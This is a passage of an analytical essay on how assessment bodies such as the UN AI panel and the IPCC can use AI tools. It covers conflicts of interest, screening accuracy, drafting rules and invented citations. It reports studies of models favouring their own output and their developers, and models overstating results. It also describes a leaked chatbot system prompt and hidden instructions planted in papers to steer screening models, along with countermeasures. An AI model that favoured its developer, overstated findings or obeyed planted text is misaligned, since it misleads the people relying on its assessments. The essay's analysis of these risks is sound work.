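Readers cannot tell from the brief alone whether money had any influence. The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but calls it a graver concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that this moves the blame from the company to the model, and that ordinary corporate liability would be reason enough to act. Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint in July, in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human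 Responsibility for AI*, about the panel's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who build it.

A financial tie or a sincere conviction could produce that emphasis. Bengio has warned for years about AI systems with goals of their own. In their July article, the critics noted that the panel's priorities resembled the research agendas of its most prominent members, but said they did not doubt those members' integrity. They proposed that the panel publish how it chose and ranked its topics, which would help whether the cause was money or conviction.

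Members' public statements are also hard to interpret, because people with quite different ties have taken similar positions. At the launch of the brief, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Her employer might explain that remark, but Maria Ressa, a journalist, also criticised talk of killer robots at the same event, and Bengio warned against "shouting very loudly".

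### Is an AI tool a conflicted participant?

Suppose a panel uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise the evidence on Anthropic's safety tests. Claude owns no shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic trains it, decides how it should behave and can change it at any time. If an Anthropic employee drafted the same summary, that would be a conflict of interest under every policy described above.

The reply that scientists use commercial instruments all the time holds for a language model that fixes punctuation or converts file formats, but not for one that selects, summarises or rates evidence. A report on Microsoft can be written in Microsoft Word because a word processor has no effect on which evidence an author thinks important. A language model's summary of 50 documents can have that effect, because it leaves material out.

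Another reply is that only a person can have an interest. That is right, so the conflict belongs to the model's developer, which could influence the text through the model. An expert who uses the model should therefore declare the developer's conflict.

The academies' definition also mentions unfair competitive advantage, which could arise even if the model were perfectly impartial. If authors paste draft findings into a developer's online service, the developer may hold text that its rivals and the public have not seen. A contract can forbid the developer's staff to look at it, but the authors would have to trust the developer to comply.

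A body should treat an AI model as having a conflict of interest whenever the model helps judge its developer, a competitor, or rules that would affect either. As with human members, this doesn't require proof of bias, though evidence about bias is useful for deciding how strictly to limit the model's role.

### What experiments have found

Models tend to favour their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models compare news summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others' about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better, the models' preference for it also grew.

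A model's preference for its own writing can change who is selected. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated recruitment for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the screening model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. Simple measures that made it harder for the model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half. An assessment body that screens papers with a model could give the same advantage to researchers who wrote their papers with it.

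A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models were usually right when they preferred their own answers, but when their answers were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer them anyway. Having the models reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

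*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) instead compared nine models' scores with a human standard, expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously, along with those of other models from the same developer. Checking one OpenAI model with another would therefore not remove the bias.

Favouring a developer is closer to an ordinary conflict of interest. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the chatbots overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, and negative words with competitors. The effect vanished when the researchers used the programming interface, where the models often could not identify themselves. When the researchers told one model that it was another,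 its preference shifted to match the false identity. The favouritism also appeared when models evaluated job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models from five companies with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was favouring the developer's own products, which some of the models did.

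A developer's staff can also introduce bias directly. In February 2025 users got Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal its standing instructions, which included an order to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. Users would have had much more trouble finding the same preference if xAI had trained it into the model.

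None of these experiments asked a model to weigh evidence about its developer's safety record in a long report, and newer models may behave differently. A body could run that test itself at little cost by taking a real incident report, swapping the companies' names, and having the model rate the severity of each version many times. If the ratings changed with the names, the size of the change would measure the bias on the task the body cared about.

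### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. In their July article, Tucker and colleagues compare three forms of it. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps individual forms confidential while a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the European Medicines Agency's approach for the UN panel. In an editor's note on the article, its publisher, Tech Policy Press, tells readers that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund supports the panel that the article criticises.

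But people often make poor use of such information. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when they kept this secret and about $24 when they had to reveal it, perhaps because they felt the volunteers had been warned. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for the increase. So writing "we used GPT-6" in an appendix to an AI assessment would do little by itself.

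Recusal goes further, because the conflicted person takes no part in the decision. The International Agency for Research on Cancer admits experts with conflicts as "invited specialists", who can share what they know but cannot chair a meeting, draft text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. A panel on AI risk could hear company researchers on the same terms, since they may be the only people who have worked with an unreleased system. If the UN panel recused its four members from American technology companies, it would still have 36 others to write any finding about those companies.

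The same rule suits AI tools. A model could search for documents about its developer or check the arithmetic in a table, while people decided which documents mattered and what they showed. Strict recusal is harder for models than for people, because every leading model comes from a company with an interest in the industry's reputation. If a panel bars Claude from a chapter on Anthropic and uses GPT-6 instead, it gives the work to a competitor's product.

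Using models from several developers reduces that problem. If Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini all summarise the same incident at OpenAI, the authors can examine the points on which the summaries differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models often make the same errors and all three developers might benefit from the same bias, such as playing down the case for liability.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, best address the problems of secrecy and control. A body can run one on its own computers, so the developer never sees the drafts and cannot change the model halfway through the work. Outsiders can rerun the same version later to check the result. Researchers can also adjust the model's internal workings. Roytburg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Breaking the Mirror* and cut unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, though the method was unreliable when the model was right to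 prefer its own answer. However, the developer still chose the training data, and any serious assessment would cover Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies that release open models.

By default, the body should run open-weight models on its own computers for confidential drafts, and compare several developers' models whenever a tool summarises evidence about a company. People without ties to that company should write the finding about it. The body should also publish what it paid for each tool. The General Assembly's resolution requires voluntary contributions to the UN panel to be public, and free access to a developer's model is a contribution.

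## Finding and selecting the evidence

Once a body has appointed its experts, they have to decide what to read. Researchers now publish about as many climate studies in a year as the IPCC assessed in its first four cycles combined, according to the IPCC workshop briefing. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the studies cited in the IPCC's first report amounted to about 60% of the climate papers in Web of Science, a large index of journals, and that the figure had fallen to around 15% by the sixth report. Some of the fall may come from IPCC authors picking better papers, but outsiders can't check this, because authors who search informally keep no list of the papers they passed over.

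People searching informally usually start from papers they already know, follow the references and ask colleagues. According to the briefing, reviews done this way often miss relevant work, leave out grey literature (evidence from outside peer-reviewed journals) and do too little to separate strong studies from weak ones. Two authors who start from different papers can reach different conclusions, with no way to show where they diverged.

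### The steps of a systematic review

A systematic review replaces these habits with a written plan that other researchers could repeat. Suppose a body wants to know whether language models help novices do laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. The review would have six steps.

1. **Question.** The reviewers fix the question and the criteria for including a study. They might admit only experiments that compare novices who had a model with novices who did not.
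2. **Search.** They run a recorded set of search terms in several databases and remove duplicates.
3. **Screening.** They read titles and abstracts, discard the records that clearly fail the criteria, and then read the full text of the rest.
4. **Extraction.** They copy the same facts from every study into a table, such as the number of novices, the model and the result.
5. **Appraisal.** They judge how far each study's design could have produced a misleading result, for example because the novices chose for themselves whether to use the model.
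6. **Synthesis.** They combine the results, statistically if the studies are similar enough, and judge what the evidence as a whole supports.

A thorough review may take years and cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026). No assessment body could afford one for every sentence it writes, but it could pay for reviews of the few questions on which a government decision is likely to depend. Al Khourdajie describes how the IPCC could either run AI tools for such reviews itself or assess AI-assisted reviews that other researchers publish. A body with a small staff and an annual deadline, like the UN panel, will probably have to rely on other people's reviews for most topics, so it needs a way to tell which ones were done carefully.

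### How the screening tools work

Screening takes up much of the labour, and researchers have tested AI on it more than on any other step. To train a classifier, experts label a sample of records as relevant or irrelevant. The software finds patterns of wording that separate the two groups, then scores every other record by how likely it is to be relevant. In a variant called active learning, the software puts the records most likely to be relevant first, reviewers label those, and the software updates its ranking. They repeat this until relevant records become rare.

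Deciding when to stop screening is the weak point. Sung (2026) used ASReview, a free active-learning program, to rank 80,298 abstracts from reviews by Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews in medicine. Of the 419 studies that belonged in the reviews, 46 (11%) fell outside the first 500 abstracts, so a team that stopped at 500 would have missed them.

A language model can screen papers without labelled examples. The reviewers write their criteria in ordinary words, and the model uses each paper's title and abstract to label it "include", "exclude" or "unclear". The results depend a good deal on the wording of the prompt. Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 open-weight models and found that asking them to check the criteria and consider reasons for exclusion raised their scores by 28.8% over a bare question. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening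 in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on older open models and reported an average recall of 83.6%, with large differences between runs.

Recall is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps, and precision is the share of kept records that are relevant. Both are needed to judge a screener, because a tool that keeps everything has perfect recall but saves no work. Reviewers usually care more about recall, since a person can discard an irrelevant paper later but nobody will recheck the rejected ones.

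### How well the tools perform

The most favourable results come from otto-SR, a set of language-model tools that its developers described in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025). On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, while human researchers kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. The developers then used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, with two people checking every discrepancy. They found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra ones may have appeared after the original searches. The additional evidence made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in another, so incomplete searching can change a review's conclusions.

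Developers who test their own product have an interest in the result, and other researchers have had less success. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared how a lead researcher, a team of four trained assistants and seven runs of language models screened the same 1,131 records for a review of the social meaning of people's gaze. The lead researcher, the assistants and GPT-5.4 (when given the records in batches) all found 82% to 83% of the eligible studies and kept a little under half of the records. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57% of the records.

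A review of AI risk is probably more like the gaze review than a review of drug trials. Researchers may call similar behaviour "deception", "scheming" or "strategic dishonesty", and a paper on "AI safety" may be about rude chatbots or people losing control of AI systems. A screener therefore has to look beyond a paper's vocabulary to work out what it is about.

Figalová and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions. The two runs had nearly identical recall but disagreed on whether to keep 94 records, 29 of which were eligible studies. If the reviewers had kept every record that either run kept, recall would have risen to about 87%, though they would have had more to read. A model trained for one review can be more consistent. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a very small model on human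 decisions from a single review. It found 91% of the relevant records and gave the same answers every time. It would also repeat its mistakes, which at least lets an auditor study them.

How well AI extracts information from papers depends on the kind of information. Otto-SR was correct on 93.1% of data points, compared with 79.7% for people. The open-weight models that Zabaleta and Lin tested gave the correct publication year 97% of the time, but even the strongest found only about a quarter of the limitations that human readers had noted in the papers. An author who relied on these extractions would miss most of those limitations.

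At least where an accepted checklist exists, Otto-SR's results cast doubt on the workshop briefing's claim that AI cannot judge a study's quality. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its ratings scored 0.98 and 0.95 against the human reference on two medical checklists and 0.74 on a third. Research on AI risk has no checklist of similar standing, so a model would have much less guidance.

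### What the RAISE guidance allows

More than 30 authors from review organisations wrote the main guidance on these tools, RAISE ("Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis"). Cochrane and three similar organisations backed its aims in a joint statement led by Flemyng (2025). Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the review. They remain responsible for the result, must have people oversee the AI and must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgment.

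Cochrane explains that the 2026 version sorts uses by how much checking they need. "Human verification" means that a person reads and corrects the whole output. "Validation within the review" means that the reviewers measure the tool's performance on their own material and then don't need to check every answer. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair's briefing to a National Academies committee that is updating its standards for systematic reviews, puts screening, extraction and appraisal in this second category. The table's position for synthesis comes from a summary in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by Nested Knowledge, which sells review software.

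| Step | What AI tools do now | RAISE position |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggest questions | Human verification |
| Search | Agents explore the literature | Acceptable for early exploration, but not for the formal search |
| Screening | Rank, keep or reject records | Validation within the review |
| Extraction | Fill in tables from full texts | Validation within the review |
| Appraisal | Apply quality checklists | Validation within the review, alongside human appraisal |
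| Synthesis | Language models combine numerical results across studies | Not acceptable |

RAISE does not set a standard for how good a tool has to be, and Flemyng acknowledges in *Right tool, right job* that there is no agreed one. Cochrane has had to set its own for a trial of two commercial tools on 10 to 15 review updates. It will drop a tool if its screening recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for recall is below 95%. The trial should be more informative than the developers' tests, and Cochrane expected results in late 2026.

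The human screeners in the gaze review would have failed the second of those tests. They found about 83% of 316 eligible studies, which gives an upper limit of roughly 87%. A body should therefore test its human screeners against the same standard as its software, and should set that standard before anyone sees the results. Since a single human screener also misses relevant studies, adding a model as a second reader may be safer than relying on the human or the model alone.

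### A worked example

Suppose a search returns 50,000 records, of which 1,000 are relevant, and the screener has a recall of 95% and a precision of 40%. It keeps 950 of the relevant records. These are 40% of everything it keeps, so the total is 950 ÷ 0.4 = 2,375 records.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for people to read | 950 | 1,425 | 2,375 |
| Rejected | 50 | 47,575 | 47,625 |
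| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

The authors have 2,375 abstracts to read instead of 50,000, but they lose 50 relevant papers. In a real review they would not know how many they had lost, but they could estimate it by reading a random sample of the 47,625 rejected records. A sample of 3,000 should contain about three relevant papers (3,000 × 50 ÷ 47,625 = 3.15). If they find three, they would estimate that the screener missed about 48 in total (3 × 47,625 ÷ 3,000).

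That estimate is rough. With a count of three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 missed papers to about 140, so the true recall could be anywhere from 87% to 99%. Even if the auditors found no missed papers, they could not conclude that there were none, because if the screener had missed 50, the sample would still contain none of them about 4% of the time. The audit also takes more reading than the screened pile, but together they come to 5,375 abstracts, or 11% of the original 50,000.

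Zabaleta and Lin's own review shows the value of auditing rejected records. They chose a screening set-up that had found every relevant record in a labelled test set, and used it on almost 41,000 other records. Then they read 500 of the 36,816 records it rejected and found two relevant papers. They treat this 0.4% as a low error rate, but the same rate across all the rejected records would mean about 147 missed papers, compared with 1,819 found. That would put recall at about 92%. The labelled set had contained at most 52 relevant records, too few to establish perfect recall.

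The missed papers may also be similar to one another, because a screener is more likely to reject a paper that uses unfamiliar terms, has a poor abstract, comes from another discipline or is in a language the model handles badly. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 relevant papers are in Chinese and the screener rejects 15 of them. Overall recall can still be 95%, while recall for Chinese papers is 25%, and the random audit would probably find only one of the 15. In an assessment of AI risk, these rejections could remove much of the evidence about Chinese models and safeguards.

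The auditors should draw extra samples from the groups of papers they suspect the tool screens poorly. They could also ask researchers who disagree with one another to name papers that any fair review would include, then check whether each one was found and kept. Unlike an audit of rejected papers, this also tests the search. If the search finds 80% of the relevant papers and the screening tool keeps 95% of those, the authors see only 76%.

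### Evidence about AI risk

Studies of screening tools have some of the same problems as research on AI risk. Otto-SR's developers tested it themselves and released the results as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. They used GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, according to the UBC Wiki, and newer models have since replaced both. A body that accepted only journal articles would have less evidence, and much of it would describe systems that few people still use.

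The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed literature where it is available, and has no standard method for judging other sources. This is workable for climate physics, where journals publish most of the important evidence, but it would not have worked for the UN panel's brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, which came out within months of the incident. The evidence on such events is mainly company statements, investigators' reports and whatever logs they release.

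Each kind of source can support some claims better than others.

| Source | What it can support | Main weakness | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | The result of an experiment | Nobody outside the team may have checked it | Methods and data that an expert can inspect |
| Company safety report | Which tests the company ran and what it reports finding | The company chooses the tests and what to publish | The exact model version, the number of attempts and the scoring method |
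| Outside evaluator's report | Results from testers who do not work for the company | The company may control access or review the text | A statement of who paid, what access the testers had and who could change the report |
| Incident record | That a particular event happened | Many incidents go unreported, so counts do not give a rate | Logs, or accounts from sources that do not depend on each other |

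What companies withhold is a separate problem, which no rule for admitting published evidence can solve.

A body could sort grey literature into three grades. A top-grade source would have an open method and a result that has been independently replicated, and could support a main finding by itself. A middle-grade source would have a method that experts can examine but no independent replication, so authors could use it only alongside other evidence. The lowest grade would cover claims without a usable method, which authors could cite to show that a company made the claim, but not that the claim is true. The authors should publish each grade with a one-sentence explanation, so that a company that objects to a low grade can respond by releasing its methods.

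Peer-reviewed papers need appraisal too. Reviewers in medicine judge bodies of evidence using a framework called GRADE, whose criteria include "indirectness", or how far the studies differ from the situation the reader cares about. Many AI tests are indirect in this sense. A company may have tested an earlier version of a model, or tested the model without the tools that customers later gave it. Such results are still indirect when published in a good journal.

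Findings about what AI cannot do go out of date faster than findings about what it can do. If a model carried out a certain cyberattack in a 2025 test, the result still shows in 2027 that models can do it, but a failed attempt is little evidence about later models. Authors should therefore attach the model version and test date to every claim about what AI cannot do, and remove or recheck the claim when a stronger model appears. They should do the same for claims that a safeguard works, since attackers also get better tools. They also need to archive a copy of each web source, because companies can revise their pages without notice.

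An assessment body can find grey literature by issuing an open call for it. The biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC did this online for its 2019 global assessment and received 1,199 additional documents. An open call lets smaller research groups and people outside the main AI companies submit evidence. It also invites lobbying, so the body should screen and grade submissions as it does all other evidence.

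### Mass-produced and planted papers

The AI tools that help reviewers read papers also help people produce them. The Norwegian Institute for Nature Research's *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses* warns of the "mass production" of low-quality reviews, which could reduce decision-makers' trust in reviews generally. This directly threatens any assessment body that relies on other people's reviews. Such a body should use a review only if its protocol, search terms and list of excluded studies are public, and should repeat part of the screening before relying on the result for a main finding.

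Software that looks for AI-written prose is a poor way to screen papers, because it makes mistakes and many honest researchers use language models to improve their English. It is better to check the research itself. Embedding models can find clusters of papers that share a template or repeat the same analysis with small changes. A person can then check whether the data exist, whether the authors are real and whether the cited works support the claims. If 40 papers analyse the same public dataset in the same way, assessment authors should count them as roughly one piece of evidence, whether people or AI wrote them.

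Bad actors might also game a screening tool to promote weak papers or suppress important findings, a concern raised in the workshop briefing. To promote a paper, an author could fill the abstract with terms the tool searches for, or hide an instruction to the model in text too small or pale for people to see. Reviewers can counter hidden text by giving the model only what is visible on the page and having a person read every paper that would change a main finding.

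Suppression is harder to detect, because someone can suppress genuine papers by adding many fabricated ones. In the example above, suppose someone adds 2,000 fabricated papers that appear to meet the criteria, and the screener keeps them all. The number of papers kept grows from 2,375 to 4,375, and precision falls from 40% to about 22%. Authors who are short of time will be tempted to tighten the screener until the number is manageable again, which would exclude genuine papers. A sudden fall in precision, or a burst of similar papers from unknown authors, is therefore a reason to investigate where the new records came from before changing the settings.

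## Drafting the assessment with language models

To turn the papers that pass screening into a chapter, authors must decide what to include, how strongly to state each point and which exceptions to mention. A language model can produce a readable chapter in minutes, but the IPCC and the UN Environment Programme have both forbidden authors to submit chapters written this way.

### The rules for IPCC and UN authors

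The IPCC's rules on AI use apply to its special report on climate change and cities, the first product of the current cycle. The working groups' co-chairs and technical staff wrote them in a guidance note, which the IPCC's workshop briefing summarises. Authors are fully responsible for the text they deliver. They may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising datasets if they document the use and check the output. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A table groups common uses by task and colour-codes them as permitted, needing caution or prohibited.

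Every chapter team must declare how it used AI, but a chapter contains many findings, so if a team declares that it used AI for translation, readers can't tell which findings depend on a translated paper. The technical support units also check all submitted material for AI-written text and plagiarism, but detection software can't reliably distinguish a paragraph that an author wrote and a model translated from one that the model wrote.

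The UN Environment Programme was stricter with the seventh edition of its *Global Environment Outlook*. Its guidance, drafted in 2023, required the experts to produce all text, research and graphics themselves. They needed the programme's approval to use generative AI, and each publication had to disclose any use. The guidance also warned that someone could use recordings of the experts to build avatars that impersonated them, and called for as little recording as possible.

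Requiring approval before authors use AI gives an organisation more control than requiring a declaration afterwards, but it works best when using AI means opening a separate program. Search engines and word processors now include language models, so an author may use one without choosing to.

Both sets of rules focus on who wrote the words. An author could ask a model which ten of 40 papers matter most, read those ten and write an honest paragraph about them herself. The model would still have made the most important decision by choosing the papers. The briefing raises a related worry, that judgment may shift from subject experts to the authors most comfortable with AI tools.

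### The Reading workshop

In February 2026 the IPCC held a Workshop on Methods of Assessment in Reading, England, to work out how its authors should use AI and systematic reviews. The University of Reading, which hosted the event, reports that the workshop produced recommendations for groups including authors, technical staff, the Bureau and governments. The recommendations have no force until one of those groups adopts them. The IPCC's report on a companion workshop about Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge likewise describes that workshop's results as "recommendations, not decisions" (IPCC, 2026).

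Governments met in Bangkok a month later and postponed the review of procedures that would have covered AI. At the same session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India argued that the Panel should approve a report on gender and diversity before anyone acted on its recommendations. Saudi Arabia complained that authors had received the results of another workshop without the Bureau's endorsement. Either government could make the same objection to advice on AI.

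The easiest route is therefore through the technical staff. The co-chairs of the cities report planned to use the workshop's recommendations as far as possible, and the impacts working group already has an AI officer. But the cities authors had held three of the usual four meetings before the workshop began, and governments are due to consider the finished report in March 2027. The three main reports could benefit more, because their authors had met only once.

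### The list of things AI "cannot do"

The workshop briefing's table of things AI "cannot do", which it presents as inherent limits, has six entries besides the one on confidence ratings.

| AI "cannot" | The briefing's reason | What kind of limit it is |
|---|---|---|
| Replace expert judgment of a study's quality | It can find a highly cited paper but can't tell whether merit or controversy earned the citations | Skill |
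| Assess causation or resolve real disagreement | It can find which side has more published support but can't weigh the underlying assumptions | Skill |
| Understand context beyond its training data | It matches patterns and can't reason about new situations | Skill, and wrong as stated |
| Settle questions of value | Scope, emphasis and framing need human deliberation | Authority |
| Ensure its own transparency | Nobody can fully explain why a model called a paper relevant, and its answers change over time | Partly unsolved science, partly a choice of tools |
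| Work without human direction | It can't choose the questions or notice that a whole approach is flawed | Authority and skill |

A model trained on literature from before 2020 could assess a climate phenomenon first observed in 2024 if someone gave it the 2024 papers to read. The briefing's entry on new situations claims otherwise, although the briefing itself describes systems that retrieve documents in this way. Models can also produce new results. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

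Models do worse at research that needs judgment, such as weighing 40 conflicting studies, and their answers there are harder to check than a proof. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It graded the answers by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

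Much of a summary author's work is picking out the key findings, so these results support the ban on AI-written text for now. They give little evidence that the limits are inherent, because two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and a 17-point gap between two language models with similar benchmark scores suggests that training matters a good deal. The evidence also comes from one organisation's tasks, and models might do better or worse on climate science.

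The entry on transparency has held up best. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that his team was turning to work with nearer-term benefits. The complaint that a model's answers change over time is easier to address, because an assessment body can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model.

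The entry on values is about who has the authority to decide, so no experiment could overturn it. Because the table mixes such questions with matters of skill, it will lose credibility as models improve, and readers may then ignore the entries that still hold. It would be better to keep one list of tasks reserved for people however capable models become, and another of tasks that models currently do badly, with the date and result of the latest test.

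### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can mislead without containing any invented facts if it drops the words that limited a result. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on abstracts and full articles from leading science and medical journals. They compared 4,900 summaries with the originals and checked whether the models had turned results about the patients in a study into claims about patients in general, changed findings from past to present tense ("the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain"), or turned descriptions into advice, such as telling doctors to prescribe the drug.

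Most of the models overgeneralised, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The Claude models did best. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is too strong unless such generalisations are rare. If 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI figure at about 35%.

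The study counts these changes as departures from the source, but some may be harmless, since a well-replicated result can justify the present tense. All ten models are also out of date. More recent evidence comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Models may report other people's findings more accurately than their own, so a body should repeat the 2025 test on whichever model it plans to use.

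Lost qualifications add up in an assessment, because authors condense studies into a chapter, the chapter into a technical summary, and the technical summary into a summary for governments. If each step had an 80% chance of keeping a given qualification, the qualification would survive all three only about half the time. In a report on AI risk, "the model did not attempt sabotage in 200 test runs" could easily become "the model does not sabotage its users". A shift from description to advice would also be a problem for the IPCC, since its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

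### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are easier to detect, yet several have reached official reports. In May 2025 a US commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some of the report's web links contained a marker that OpenAI's software inserts, which is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT or a similar tool.

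The consulting firm Deloitte made similar errors in a review of an automated welfare system. The Australian government paid about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed non-existent works to real scholars. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee. The government said that the recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, a reader who has found an invented quotation has little reason to trust the rest of the analysis.

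CBC News could not trace at least 15 sources cited in a 2025 plan for schools in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. One of them matched a made-up example in a university's guide to formatting references. Nobody has proved that a language model produced these references, and a person could have copied them from elsewhere without reading the sources.

In all three cases outsiders found the errors after publication, though a search of library catalogues would have caught many of them beforehand. Such a search cannot show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, so someone also has to compare the two.

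### What authors gain from writing together

Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues argue in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) that the IPCC would have reason to be careful even if future models overcame all these weaknesses. One of them, Oliver Geden, is a vice-chair of the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. They see the IPCC's core function as creating a consensus with scientific authority and political legitimacy, and think AI might excel at synthesising the science while undermining the legitimacy. Hundreds of researchers spend several years reasoning together to develop a shared understanding of climate change. Some of them then agree a summary with governments, and negotiators at the UN climate talks usually don't reopen it. A model could write an equally accurate text, but without this process, governments would not have agreed to it.

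Buck and colleagues explore four scenarios that differ in how far people trust AI and how much it does on its own. They present these as thought experiments, not forecasts. In "rise of the agents", people trust AI and let it act with little supervision. Agents continuously screen new papers and update draft chapters, keeping a log for authors to verify. The authors become checkers and managers. People used to instant answers start to find the IPCC's long cycle obsolete.

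In the "superior truth machine" scenario, people still direct the work but regard AI output as better than their own. Groups with a political or scientific agenda run the same literature through a model and publish "shadow versions" of IPCC reports. Some appear during the review, and their sponsors complain that the IPCC ignored superior work. Readers can pick whichever version suits them. Buck and colleagues ask whether each chapter team should produce its own AI version and justify every difference from it. That might show what the experts add, but it could also exhaust and demoralise them.

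Two scenarios begin with distrust. In "anticipatory resistance", the IPCC restricts AI. Authors who don't work in English benefit most from translation tools, so critics accuse rich countries of using the restrictions to keep control. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native speakers needed 91% more time to read English papers and 51% more to write them. In "public backlash", highly automated tools are available but the public has turned against them. Critics use detection software to discredit IPCC reports, author teams split over whether to use AI, and outsiders mistake the dispute over methods for one over climate science.

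Rival AI-written assessments may be an even bigger problem for a panel on AI risk. The companies it assesses own the strongest models, including some unreleased ones. Within a day of a critical report, one of them could publish a polished alternative and claim that its model was a better analyst than the panel. The panel's best defence would be to publish its sources and reasons for each main finding. To dispute a finding, the company would then have to identify a source the panel missed or a mistake in the panel's reasoning.

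The case for protecting joint deliberation is weaker if overloaded authors already do too little of it. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) found that the climate literature grew by more than 500% between the fourth and sixth reports, and the number of review comments by more than 260%. The four author meetings total only about 20 days, and authors spend much of that time on drafts and comments. If software took over the clerical work, they could spend more of those days arguing about the evidence.

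Authors might spend the time that AI saves them on reading more papers, because there will always be more unread ones. They also form their views partly by drafting. Struggling to fit six conflicting studies into a paragraph gives an author an opinion about the studies, and someone who has only edited a model's paragraph may come to a meeting with opinions only about the text. Buck and colleagues don't measure this effect, but they call for research on how authors use AI. A body could run a trial on a minor report, with some teams using AI only for clerical work and others using it for first drafts as well, and then ask the members of each team to explain their findings without notes.

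### A drafting procedure

Until such trials show otherwise, people should write the claims and AI should check them. For each main finding, the work could go as follows.

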